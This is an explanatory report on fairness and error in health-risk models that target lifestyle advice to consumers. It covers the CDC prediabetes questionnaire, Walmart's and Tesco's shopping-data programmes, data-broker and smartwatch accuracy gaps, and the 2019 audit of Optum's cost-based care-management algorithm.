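# Fairness and harms of health-risk models that direct lifestyle advice to consumers

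## How health-risk scores are used to send lifestyle advice

Health-risk models estimate how likely a person is to develop a disease, or to have one already without knowing it. Doctors have used such estimates for decades, for instance to decide who should take a cholesterol-lowering drug. Public health agencies, insurers and retailers can use related methods outside the clinic to choose whom to advise about diet, exercise, weight or check-ups. The advice is usually mild, such as a link to a course, a voucher for vegetables or a suggestion to get a blood test. But someone still has to decide who gets it and what it says, and a calculation that works well for the population as a whole can work badly for one ethnic group, for women or for people on low incomes.

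A risk score is a number a model gives a person to show how likely they are to have a particular health outcome in the future. Targeting means using a risk score to decide who receives advice, an offer or a place on a programme.

### From data to advice

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to offer a course to customers who are likely to develop type 2 diabetes. It starts with loyalty-card records of what people bought. It might add ages and addresses from the sign-up form, or buy further details from a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people it has no direct relationship with.

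The chain also needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. A diagnosis of diabetes within five years would be the natural choice, but supermarkets don't usually hold their customers' medical records. The chain would have to find a partner that does, such as an insurer, or use a proxy, which is a measurable substitute for the outcome that matters, such as a year's medical costs in place of illness. Diagnoses are also an imperfect label, because people who rarely see a doctor can have diabetes for years before anyone records it. A model that predicts diagnoses will therefore tend to rate these people as healthier than they are.

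The supermarket chain's analysts fit a model to data on past customers to find which purchases and characteristics tended to precede a diagnosis. They then use the model to give each current customer a score, such as a 20% chance of a diagnosis within five years. The customer may never have told the supermarket anything about their health, but the score is inferred health data, meaning a conclusion about someone's health drawn from data that are not medical records.

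The chain then sets a cut-off and selects people who score above it. Its budget often determines the cut-off. If the course has 1,000 places, the chain sets the cut-off so that 1,000 people score above it.

Two customers with the same 20% risk score may need different advice. If one is overweight and the other has a strong family history, a letter about portion sizes will suit the first better. Many programmes send the same advice to everyone above the cut-off. Others add a step to choose the recommendation, as the South African insurer Discovery does in its Personal Health Pathways programme. Programmes deliver the advice by app notification, letter, phone call or coupon, and each channel reaches some people more easily than others.

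Finally, people respond or don't, and their responses become new data that can distort the next model. If the customers who got letters go for blood tests and the rest do not, next year's new diagnoses will cluster among the people the old score picked. If analysts refit the model on those records, it will seem to confirm that the old score was right.

### Three cases

Few real programmes contain all of these stages, and some that appear to predict disease do not. The clearest and simplest example of a genuine score is the American Diabetes Association's *Prediabetes Risk Test* (2024), a short questionnaire issued with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and adapted from a 2009 article by Bang and colleagues in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Prediabetes means blood sugar above the normal range but below the threshold for diabetes. People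 answer questions about age, sex, weight, family history, blood pressure and physical activity, and add up their points. On the copy of the form in ChristianaCare's *Prediabetes Risk Test* (2020), each of the following adds one point: a past diagnosis of diabetes in pregnancy, a parent or sibling with diabetes, a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and not being physically active.

The online version gives a score out of 10, and the CDC classes anyone scoring 5 or above as at high risk of having prediabetes. The score estimates a person's present condition, which a blood test can check within days, though the form also describes a high score as a warning of future type 2 diabetes. High scorers are advised to share the result with a doctor and ask for that blood test. They also see a link to the National Diabetes Prevention Program, which the campaign's *Find a Program* page describes as 22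 one-hour sessions over a year. The CDC's *Preventing Type 2 Diabetes* presents the blood test as the step between the score and the course, but the eligibility rules don't always require one. According to NIDDK, the US government's diabetes research institute, adults whose weight is high enough for their height can qualify with a positive result on the questionnaire instead.

The CDC leads the programme, and separate organisations teach the course locally or online. The test is free. Who pays for the course depends on a person's insurance. A CDC guide for course providers mentions a dedicated version for patients with Medicare Part B, the part of the public scheme for older Americans that covers doctors' visits.

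Few people go from the test to the course. By spring 2020, more than 3.4 million people had completed the test on the campaign's website, and a little over 124,000 had gone on to the course's own site, according to the CDC's *National Prediabetes Awareness Campaign*. That is under 4%, although the 3.4 million include people with low scores, who had no particular reason to continue. The CDC also runs an online resource with games, videos and a personal action plan, which the CDC's *Path 2 Prevention* describes as a bridge between the test and enrolment.

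Walmart's Everyday Health Signals bases its advice on people's purchases rather than their answers to questions. Walmart launched it in May 2025 for members of Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to standard Medicare, working first with the benefits company NationsBenefits (Walmart, 2025). Members who opt in connect their Walmart.com account, and software uses their purchases there to produce a nutrition analysis, practical tips and shopping lists. Walmart and Soda Health, a company that administers health benefits, later announced that they had extended the system to some members of Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Those members choose a wellness goal and get guidance to match.

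By Walmart's account, Everyday Health Signals analyzes purchases and uses a "personalization engine", without assigning labels such as diagnoses or estimating anyone's chance of falling ill. According to the Soda Health announcement, however, health plans may use the insights to coordinate care and identify further benefits for a member. Plans also hold medical claims and could in principle add shopping data to their own risk models, though neither company has announced that any plan does so. It is also unclear when a grocery record would count as health information. Walmart's *Washington Consumer Health Data Privacy Notice*, which covers only customers in that state, excludes purchases that do not identify a person's health status, and it doesn't mention Everyday Health Signals by name.

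The guidance is free to members. Fierce Healthcare's *Walmart launches AI-enabled platform to encourage healthy eating* describes the system as a product for insurers and benefit managers, which suggests that they pay for it, but Walmart announced no price. Walmart could also gain from members' purchases, because it sells the products on the shopping lists it suggests. About two-thirds of Medicare Advantage members never use their allowance for over-the-counter products, and Grocery Dive reported that Walmart wants to tap the billions of dollars that members forfeit each year. The suggestions may still be good, but Walmart's interest in sales is a reason to want evidence on whether members' diets improve, and the launch announcements include none.

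Everyday Health Signals has since expanded beyond health plans. Walmart's *New Year, New You* (2026) announced a Nutrition Hub that uses it to recommend food and recipes to customers. The hub remains opt-in, and Walmart's *Healthier Choices* lists it as available on the website and the app.

The third case is an idea that Ken Murphy, chief executive of the British supermarket Tesco, described at a retail conference in September 2024. He said the company's loyalty scheme, Clubcard, could "nudge" shoppers towards healthier food. For example, a customer whose shopping over time contained two and a half times the recommended amount of salt would get a message suggesting lower-sodium replacements for the sake of their heart. Guinness (2024) reported in *Tesco could use AI to encourage Clubcard shoppers to make healthier choices* that about 22 million people belonged to the scheme and that shoppers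 used the card in 80% of transactions in Tesco's stores. A privacy group objected, and Tesco said it was not currently considering a rollout.

Murphy's example has data, an implied cut-off and a piece of advice, but no disease label. The salt in the basket is compared with a dietary guideline, and the link to heart disease is assumed. Tesco's later schemes were milder still. Its *Health in Focus* (2025) reports that in summer 2025 the company invited 2.4 million customers to earn personalised stamps on fresh fruit and vegetables and exchange them for points and vouchers. The report also describes tailored newsletters with health tips. Tesco runs these schemes itself, and the report mentions no disease-risk score. In April 2026 the company offered about 280,000 staff a trial of an AI assistant that plans meals and can draw on a customer's shopping history, with a launch to all customers due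 later in the year, according to Retail IT Insights' *Tesco Launches Large-Scale Colleague Trial Of New AI Assistant* (2026). Tesco also uses the same data for purposes unrelated to diet. *Tesco taps into Clubcard data for insurance opportunities* (Visavadia, 2026) reported that the company was using insights from roughly 24 million Clubcard customers to find gaps in the insurance market.

Of the three systems, only the questionnaire clearly scores disease risk, which affects how each can be checked for unfairness. Researchers can compare a prediabetes score with blood tests, and some have audited the questionnaire this way across ethnic groups. A tip to buy more vegetables is not a prediction, so auditing it would mean finding out who gets such tips and whether they help.

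### How accurate is a score?

The imaginary supermarket has 10,000 shoppers, of whom 1,000 will develop diabetes. It invites the 1,000 with the highest scores, 300 of whom would develop the disease.

Sensitivity is the share of people selected by the score among those who will have the outcome. Here it is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, and the other 700 future cases get no invitation. The false positive rate is the share selected among those who will not have the outcome, here 700 out of 9,000, or 7.8%. Those same 700 people make up 70% of the 1,000 invited, so most invitations went to people who were never going to develop diabetes, even though the false positive rate sounds low.

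Choosing 1,000 people at random would find about 100 future cases. The model finds about 300 among the 1,000 people it selects, but it still misses most future cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the invitation helps those who need it and how much it burdens those who don't.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of people scored at 20% have the outcome. Of the 1,000 invited shoppers, 30% went on to develop diabetes, so a well-calibrated model would have given them scores averaging about 30%. If the model overstated everyone's risk but kept them in the same order, the supermarket would invite the same people, and sensitivity and the false positive rate would not change. But a letter that quoted the score would frighten its readers with an inflated number. And if the supermarket had invited everyone scoring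 above 20%, instead of the 1,000 shoppers with the highest scores, the overstatement would have led it to invite many more people.

Groups can differ greatly on all these measures without changing the overall figures. If the 10,000 shoppers were split into two groups of 5,000, each with 500 future cases, the 300 cases that the score found might consist of 200 from group A and 100 from group B. Sensitivity would then be 40% for A and 20% for B. The 700 needless invitations might go to 250 people in A and 450 in B, giving false positive rates of 5.6% and 10%.

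### Missing out and being singled out

Group B in that example fares worse in both basic ways. More of its future cases miss out on useful help, and more of its healthy members receive attention they don't need, which may be unwelcome or even harmful.

With the prediabetes questionnaire the main worry is missing out. A low scorer on the CDC's *Could You Have Prediabetes?* reads that they are at low risk and should "keep up the good work", which is poor advice for anyone whom the points have underrated. The form itself contains a likely example. Asian Americans face a raised risk of type 2 diabetes at lower weights than other people, about 15 pounds below the weights that earn the first point, as a note on the American Diabetes Association's *Prediabetes Risk Test* explains. The note suggests talking to a doctor about a blood test. It does not change the total, so someone who looks only at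 the number can go away reassured. (The course does make the adjustment in its entry rules, with a lower minimum body mass index for Asian Americans, 23 instead of 25.)

People can also miss out on lifestyle advice before any score exists. At its launch, Everyday Health Signals analysed the Walmart.com purchases of members who opted in and whose health plan took part. It has much less data on someone who buys groceries in the store and pays cash.

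Murphy's salt message raises the opposite worry, because it would comment on the heart health of people who had signed up for discounts. Some would be glad of it, but others might resent it, have a partner who reads it first, or be buying for a household of six. A message about weight could do more damage, especially to someone with an eating disorder. If a company sent such messages mostly to one ethnic group or to poorer neighbourhoods, the people targeted could reasonably feel watched.

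A group for which the model has low sensitivity has reason to complain if the people selected get something useful, such as a free place on a course that works. If they instead get a lecture about their habits, or a mark on a file that an insurer might later read, the group with the high false positive rate has reason to complain. The same score can cause both problems when a retailer uses it to give out vouchers one year and passes it to an insurer the next.

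## Consumer data as evidence about health, and who it misses

Many of these errors start before anyone fits a model. Analysts have to turn receipts, data brokers' files and perhaps readings from fitness watches into numbers that vary with health, and each of these sources describes some people badly or leaves them out.

### What a shopping basket shows

A loyalty-card record lists products, prices, quantities and times. Analysts can match the products to a nutrition database, add up the salt or fibre a customer buys in a month, and use the totals in a model. *Shopping Data for Population Health Surveillance* (Suhag, Burgess and Skatova, 2025) describes several studies in which purchases were associated with health. One linked purchases to prescriptions and found that calories and the variety of nutrients were the strongest predictors of high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes.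 In another, people with ovarian cancer had bought more pain relief and indigestion remedies in the months before their diagnosis. Purchase records also avoid a weakness of diet surveys, in which people forget what they ate or give a more flattering answer.

A loyalty card records what somebody bought, but a health-risk model needs data on what they ate. People waste food, share it and eat out. They often buy alcohol from shops that have no loyalty scheme, and cigarettes at a separate counter. Illness can also change what people buy, as when someone switches to sugar-free drinks after a diabetes diagnosis. A model fitted to existing diagnoses could then treat diet drinks as a sign of diabetes and give a high risk score to people who drink them for the taste.

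Household size can cause large errors. Tesco's chief executive imagined a message for a customer who buys two and a half times the recommended amount of salt. If the chain counted only the cardholder, a family of four that bought exactly the recommended amount for four people would look like one person eating four times the recommendation. The chain could divide by the number of people at home if it knew that number, but the average would still hide who eats the most salt.

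Shopping elsewhere causes the opposite error. Someone who lives alone and eats two and a half times the recommended amount of salt, but buys half of it from a discount store, would appear to eat only 1.25 times that amount and get no message. Paying cash and leaving the card at home has the same effect. In a Finnish study that Suhag and colleagues cite, beer purchases gave a fair to good estimate of how often people drank beer, and the accuracy depended on how much of their shopping they did with the retailer studied.

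According to the same review, loyalty-card data may over-represent, relative to the general population, older people, women, smaller households, and people with more education and income. Researchers estimating a whole country's diet can partly correct for this by giving more weight to shoppers from under-represented groups. This weighting doesn't help a retailer choose whom to invite to a course, because people without a card aren't on its list.

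### Lifestyle data from brokers

Data brokers offer retailers and insurers information they lack about consumers. In 2018 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and the broadcaster NPR investigated how American health insurers used such data. One broker, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, said it predicted a person's medical costs from 442 non-medical attributes. Its sources included property records, bankruptcies, criminal records and mobile phone numbers.

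LexisNexis has said that people who move to a smaller home tend to have higher health costs, and that owners of more valuable homes are less likely to return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. A model can use such patterns without anyone knowing the reason for them. Some people downsize because they are ill, and others because their children have left. When a reporter asked, a company director agreed that someone who matched a high-cost profile could be healthy.

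LexisNexis said it had checked its scores against insurance claims and clinical data, but it would not share its methods and had published nothing in peer-reviewed journals, so outsiders couldn't test whether the scores worked equally well for different groups. ProPublica also reported that the insurer Aetna had obtained a broker's data on millions of people, including whether they owned a gun or liked to run marathons, and had merged it with its own patient information. Aetna said it used the combined data to predict repeat emergency visits and hospital admissions and to contact members who might need help, not to set prices.

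LexisNexis Risk Solutions still sells forecasts of this kind. Its *Predict Outcomes and Improve Member Engagement using Social Determinants of Health Data* advertises predictions of total cost, hospital stays, emergency visits and a "stress index" for new health plan members who have no medical claims yet. Its *Socioeconomic Health Scores* describes a 12-month risk score for new members and those who don't use their benefits, where a score above 1 means above-average risk. The consulting firm Deloitte offers something similar to public agencies. Its *HealthPrism* lists 1,700 variables on 335 million people in the US, compiled from more than 50 commercial datasets.

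Both companies present their data as a way to find people whom ordinary health records overlook. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Social Drivers of Health Insights* advertises data on "nearly 100%" of US adults and a matching precision above 99.9%. According to the small print on the same page, the underlying records may contain errors and buyers should verify them independently. These statements can both be true because matching precision measures whether a record belongs to the right person, and a correctly matched record can still be ten years out of date. Coverage of nearly everyone also doesn't mean equal detail, since a broker might hold an old address for one adult and hundreds of facts about another.

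Race is often missing from the data. When people haven't reported it, Deloitte predicts it from their surname and place of residence. This lets an agency compare groups it otherwise couldn't identify. But the method will put some people in the wrong group, such as a Black family with a common English surname in a mostly white suburb, and an audit that relied on it would miss whatever happened to them.

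### How often brokers are right

Researchers have not been able to examine the commercial health scores, but they have tested brokers' simpler claims about consumers. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, ran three field tests covering 19 brokers. In one, they looked up the profiles that 14 brokers had attached to the web browsers of survey panel members whose age and gender they knew. Accuracy on gender ranged from 25.7% to 62.7% by broker and averaged 42.3%, while guessing would have been right about half the time. Relative to chance, the brokers did better on age. When they placed someone in the 35 to 44 bracket, they were right 32% of the time, compared with about 18% for a random pick.

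Data on interests was more accurate still. About 82% of the people whom brokers had tagged as interested in fitness said they were, compared with 48% of the population. The test was generous, though, because it counted anyone interested in fitness content. A health programme would also learn little from the tag, because people who want to read about exercise may not do any.

All these profiles were built from browsing records for advertisers. A health plan usually has its members' names and addresses, which identify people more reliably than a browser does, so the error rates may not apply to a product like LexisNexis's. Accuracy on gender was 51.4% in households without children and 37.2% in households with them, which Neumann and colleagues attributed to several people sharing a device. This finding probably applies more widely, because a family's loyalty-card purchases can also be mistaken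 for one person's.

The brokers often had no prediction for a panel member. Tucker (2023) reports in *Algorithmic Exclusion* that the study had recruited 35,000 members. Eight of the 14 brokers each had predictions for fewer than 600 of them, and the broker with the widest reach had predictions for about 14,300.

Later work by Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024), *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, used five field tests and 15 brokers to examine who gets left out. People with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be correct. Race, gender, type of job and household arrangements often mattered too, though this varied by country and between online and offline data. Differences between the brokers, including their methods, helped explain who had a profile but explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. The researchers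 attribute the pattern to people on lower incomes having smaller digital footprints, because they spend less time online and own fewer devices, which leaves them in a "data desert". If that is right, a health programme can't fix the problem just by switching to a broker with better software.

The test closest to what a health plan would do used Experian, a large data broker and credit bureau. Until April 2021, Experian let customers upload a list of names and addresses and buy more details about the people on it. For *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński selected 35,720 registered voters in North Carolina, with equal numbers from four ethnic groups and the same spread of ages in each. They uploaded the names and addresses, bought each person's age, and compared it with the voter roll.

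| Voters | No match | Age wrong by more than a year | Age correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, any race | 27% | 23% | 51% |
| Asian | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| Black | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| White | 18% | 17% | 64% |

Experian's data were least accurate for young people. The company had the correct age for only 32% of Hispanic voters under 26, against 65% of those over 54. Accuracy also varied with local poverty, but the gaps between ethnic groups remained after Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and the poverty rate of each person's postcode.

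The study covers one broker, one state and one fact per person, and Experian's data may have improved since. But everyone in the sample was registered to vote, and unregistered people tend to be poorer and appear in fewer official records, so the true gaps could well be larger. The question still matters commercially because Experian, in partnership with the health-data company Komodo Health, now offers lifestyle attributes joined to de-identified clinical data.

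To build a profile, a broker has to recognise that several records belong to the same person, usually from a name, address, phone number or email address. Tucker points out that each of these is less stable for people with less money, so brokers are more likely to lose track of them. The poorest American households move often, sometimes in and out of shelters. Phone companies reassign almost 35 million numbers a year, and a recycled number can lead a broker to merge two strangers' records. Other researchers told her that loans to Black borrowers more often had misspelt names or incomplete addresses, though she treats this as an anecdote.

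An ordinary audit can overlook all this because it tends to leave out people without a score. Suppose 100 people in a neighbourhood will develop diabetes, and the model has enough data to score 70 of them and selects 35. An auditor who looked only at people with scores would report a sensitivity of 50%, but for the whole neighbourhood it is 35%. Tucker looked at one published framework for auditing algorithms and found that only one of its 12 components dealt with input data. That component covered whether the data were representative, but not whether any were missing.

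Some people may benefit from being missing from consumer data. Tucker notes that people at high risk of illness might be better off if an insurer couldn't identify them, and many people would like a supermarket to know less about them.

### Watches and skin

A fitness watch gives more direct evidence about the body than a receipt does. It shines green light into the wrist and records how much comes back. Blood absorbs light, so this amount rises and falls with every heartbeat, and software counts the beats. Most watches combine heart rate with movement and details such as the wearer's age to estimate how many calories an activity used. An insurer or exercise programme could use any of these readings to calculate a score or decide what advice to send.

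Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs green light too. In principle this weakens the signal from darker skin, and high body fat can also interfere with it. It is less clear whether the effect is large enough to matter in practice. In *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026) tested Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Garmin watches against a chest strap on 58 people who cycled at moderate and vigorous intensity. A preprint of the study, *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Diverse Populations* (2026), reported larger percentage errors in people with darker skin and in people with a higher body mass index. The participants had skin types III to V on the standard six-step scale, so the study did not cover the palest or darkest skin.

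Other tests have found no such gap. *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* concluded that errors grew when people changed the intensity of their exercise but generally did not differ by skin tone. The review *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, citing several studies that found larger errors in darker skin and a study of six commercial devices that found no significant effect. Crude measurement of skin tone may partly explain the disagreement. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) reports that no earlier study had measured the melanin in people's skin.

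Heart rate is also easier to measure than blood pressure, since the watch only has to time the pulses. The same sensor estimates blood pressure from the size and shape of each pulse, which a weak signal may distort more than its timing. The blood-pressure review treats this as a plausible risk that nobody has yet demonstrated. Before using these readings to send people for check-ups, a programme would need to test their accuracy across skin tones.

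Calorie estimates are poor for almost everyone. *Comparison of smartwatch-derived energy expenditure estimation during outdoor activities* (Cho, Campillo Rodriguez and Slade, 2026) cites studies with errors of 25% to 70%. For a workout that uses 300 calories, that is an error of 75 to 210 calories, enough to make any advice about how much to eat afterwards unreliable. People with obesity, whom weight-loss programmes are meant to help, have particular reason to distrust the estimates, because even the method that researchers most often use to estimate energy use from body movement has known errors for them. *Developing and comparing a new BMI inclusive energy expenditure algorithm* (Wei, Romano and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem and presents an alternative for smartwatches that was built to address it.

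A watch can only take readings from someone who wears it. For programmes that choose people by these readings, the gap between people who own a watch and people who don't may matter more than any difference between skin tones.

### How a blank comes to look like good health

When data are missing, the model usually produces a score anyway, and the score is often too low. Suppose a simple model starts everyone at a 5% risk of diabetes and adds 10 percentage points each for high blood pressure and raised blood sugar, if they are on record. Two people have both conditions. One sees a doctor regularly and scores 25%. The other hasn't seen one for years, has neither condition on record, and scores 5%. With a cut-off of 20%, only the first gets an invitation. The software stores "no diagnosis on record" as a zero, whether a doctor has tested the person and found them healthy or no doctor has tested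 them.

Analysts have ways to handle gaps in the data, but none is fully satisfactory. They can fill each gap with the average value, but this gives a sick person a middling score, and most programmes invite only the highest scorers, so that person is usually left out. They can also add a marker for missing data and let the model estimate what a gap implies. But if the label is a recorded diagnosis, people with gaps in their records often lack a diagnosis too, so the model will associate gaps with good health, and this will appear correct in the data.

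A study of children with asthma at a single clinic suggests how this might look in practice. Razzano (2026) includes it in a review of work on low-income patients, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*. The researchers tested two models that estimated a child's chance of an asthma attack within a year, and used housing data to identify the poorest quarter of families. Their main measure of error was the average of the false positive rate and the share of real cases that a model missed. By this measure, the error rate for the poorest children was 1.35 times that for the rest with one model and 1.25 times with the other. In the data used to build the models, asthma severity was missing for 41% of the poorest children and 24% of the rest.

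The first model's sensitivity was 38% for the poorest children and 59% for the others, so most of the gap came from attacks it failed to predict. But only eight of the poorest children in the test group had an attack, so 38% means the model identified three of them. Identifying one more would have raised the figure to 50%. The study also found missing records and larger errors together, but it didn't establish that one caused the other.

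Larger studies give the idea some support, with exceptions. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* tested dementia predictions in two groups of patients and found higher error rates for poorer people in every comparison except with one model in one group. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, however, found that models for childhood obesity did slightly better for Black patients and for those on Medicaid than for patients overall. One possible reason is that any clinic can record a child's weight, while recording asthma severity takes a doctor who knows the child. All of these models used medical records, so they are only indirect evidence about consumer data, but a sparse purchase history should cause errors in much the same way as a sparse medical record.

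Brokers offer their data partly to fill gaps in medical records. LexisNexis, for example, has a score for health plan members who don't use their benefits and so have almost nothing in their medical files. The score might help with someone who is well off and avoids doctors, but the broker may also have little data on someone who is poor.

### Inferring a need or asking about it

A programme could avoid much of this by asking people about themselves, as the prediabetes questionnaire does. People skip questions and may not know their family history, but they don't need a loyalty card or a stable address to answer.

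*Making the Most of Limited Resources* (2026) compared the two approaches for food insecurity, meaning uncertain access to enough food. An American insurer had surveyed its members about it, and researchers tried to predict their answers from age, gender, insurance type, medical claims and facts about each person's area. The model looked acceptable overall. It ranked a member who reported food insecurity above one who didn't 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But with the cut-off set at a 50% predicted chance of food insecurity, it flagged none of the commercially insured members, although 19% of them had reported food insecurity. It flagged 97% of members on Medicaid, of whom 65% had reported it.

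The model had in effect sorted people by type of insurance. When the researchers fitted it to Medicaid members alone, the 76% fell to 54%, barely better than a coin toss. A food programme that relied on the model would have offered help to nearly everyone on Medicaid, including many who didn't need it, and to none of the commercial members who did. A lower cut-off would have picked up some of those commercial members, but the model wasn't good at distinguishing them from commercial members who didn't need help either (66%).

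A hospital study seems to suggest the opposite. Mazurenko, Hirsh and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models in identifying patients*, gave 1,101 emergency patients in Indianapolis a questionnaire on needs such as food, housing and transport. They then predicted who would need social services within 30 days, once from the answers and once from the patients' records. On the same ranking measure, the predictions from the records scored 76.5% and those from the questionnaire scored 58%.

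The outcome they predicted explains a good deal of this. A patient counted as needing services if the hospital's referrals, appointments, orders or notes indicated it, so the records model was using older records to predict newer ones. About 63% of patients reported food insecurity, and the share was nearly the same whether or not the hospital had marked them as needing services. Either many food-insecure patients didn't want a social worker, which the researchers consider possible, or staff didn't notice them. The records model was good at predicting what the hospital would do, which helps with planning staff time but much less with finding people the hospital overlooks. The accuracy of both methods also differed by race and ethnicity, and the questionnaire worked best for white patients.

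Asking everyone costs money, and some people are reluctant to tell an insurer or a hospital that they can't afford food. A programme could use a model to decide whom to ask first, as long as it also asked some people with low scores to find out whom the model was missing. How much any of this helps is still mostly unknown. Only one of the 17 studies in Razzano's review evaluated a programme to help the patients identified, and that programme offered financial assistance to people with cancer.

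## Predicting medical costs instead of illness

A model with complete records for everyone can predict its label accurately for every group and still direct help to the wrong people if the label is a poor proxy for what the programme is meant to address. The best-known example is using a year's medical costs to measure illness. Insurers have exact cost data, and sick people generally cost more than healthy ones, but cost is not a reliable measure of illness when two equally ill groups get different amounts of care.

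Suppose hospitals and doctors spend $2,500 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A, but only $1,875 on patients in group B, who find it harder to get appointments. A care programme admits anyone whose predicted cost reaches $7,500. Patients in A qualify with three conditions, but patients in B need four, because treating three of theirs costs only $5,625.

If each group has 100 people with three conditions and 50 with four, the programme admits 150 people from A and 50 from B, although the groups are equally ill. Every cost prediction was correct, so an auditor who checked calibration against cost would find nothing wrong in either group. The auditor would find the problem only by comparing the scores with illness. If three conditions are enough to need the programme, its sensitivity is 100% in A and 33% in B.

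Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call this label choice bias in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such models. They advise writing down what a model should predict next to what it does predict, and looking for groups in which the two differ. In their work with insurers, hospitals and government agencies, they found this mismatch far more often than models that had the right label but predicted it badly for some groups. Automated checks will not find the mismatch, because someone must first decide what the model should predict.

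### The 2019 audit

In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that this was happening on a large scale. They examined a commercial score that American health systems and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. Outsiders can rarely examine commercial models in detail, but these researchers had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health records.

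The patients came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, and 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

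Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar medical costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5%, they were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

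The cause was a gap in spending. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care and more emergency visits and dialysis. A simple comparison of averages would have hidden the gap, because Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2, and their care cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540.

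The data could not show why less money was spent on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons including difficulty with transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

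To estimate how many people the gap had kept out, the researchers simulated swaps at the cut-off. They replaced white patients above it with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have in the year being predicted, and that information isn't available when a model makes its prediction. The study's most quoted result is therefore not an estimate of what a better model would achieve.

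### Changing only the label

A second experiment gives a more realistic idea of what an organisation could gain. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, without using race, and changed only the label. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%, based on the third of the data set aside for testing.

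| Label | Black share of those selected | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the people selected. (The 14.1% differs from the commercial score's 17.7% because it comes from a new model, trained on one hospital's patients instead of national data.) The people selected this way accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but for almost the same share of its avoidable spending. If a care programme saves money, it does so mostly by keeping people out of hospital, so even a manager who cared only about the budget would have little reason to prefer total costs. The avoidable-cost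 model would have suited that manager better, and it also selected more Black patients and sicker patients than the total-cost model.

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, so in principle they could have corrected for the score's errors. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the people with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%.

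### The developer's response

The article did not name the product, but journalists soon identified the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Before publication, Optum had repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and found the same pattern. After adjusting for risk score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then replaced only the model's label with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, in a test, but the article described an improved product only as a goal for future development.

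Optum was less accommodating in public. In *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Morse quotes a company statement that calls the researchers' conclusions "misleading". Optum said the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost", and that health systems were meant to combine it with other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The model did predict cost well, but the researchers objected that cost was the wrong thing to predict. Optum's account of the product's intended use is fair, though at this hospital doctors' choices had hardly changed the racial mix.

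New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue. Government Technology reported that they told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it. Eight of the largest American health insurers and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

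### Do all cost models have this problem?

The audit covered only one hospital. Optum's national figures address that limitation, but they concern the same product. The evidence on other models is mixed. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) found racial bias in a nationally representative American survey and showed that care-management models trained on the survey data had the same bias. Simple statistical corrections reduced the bias considerably.

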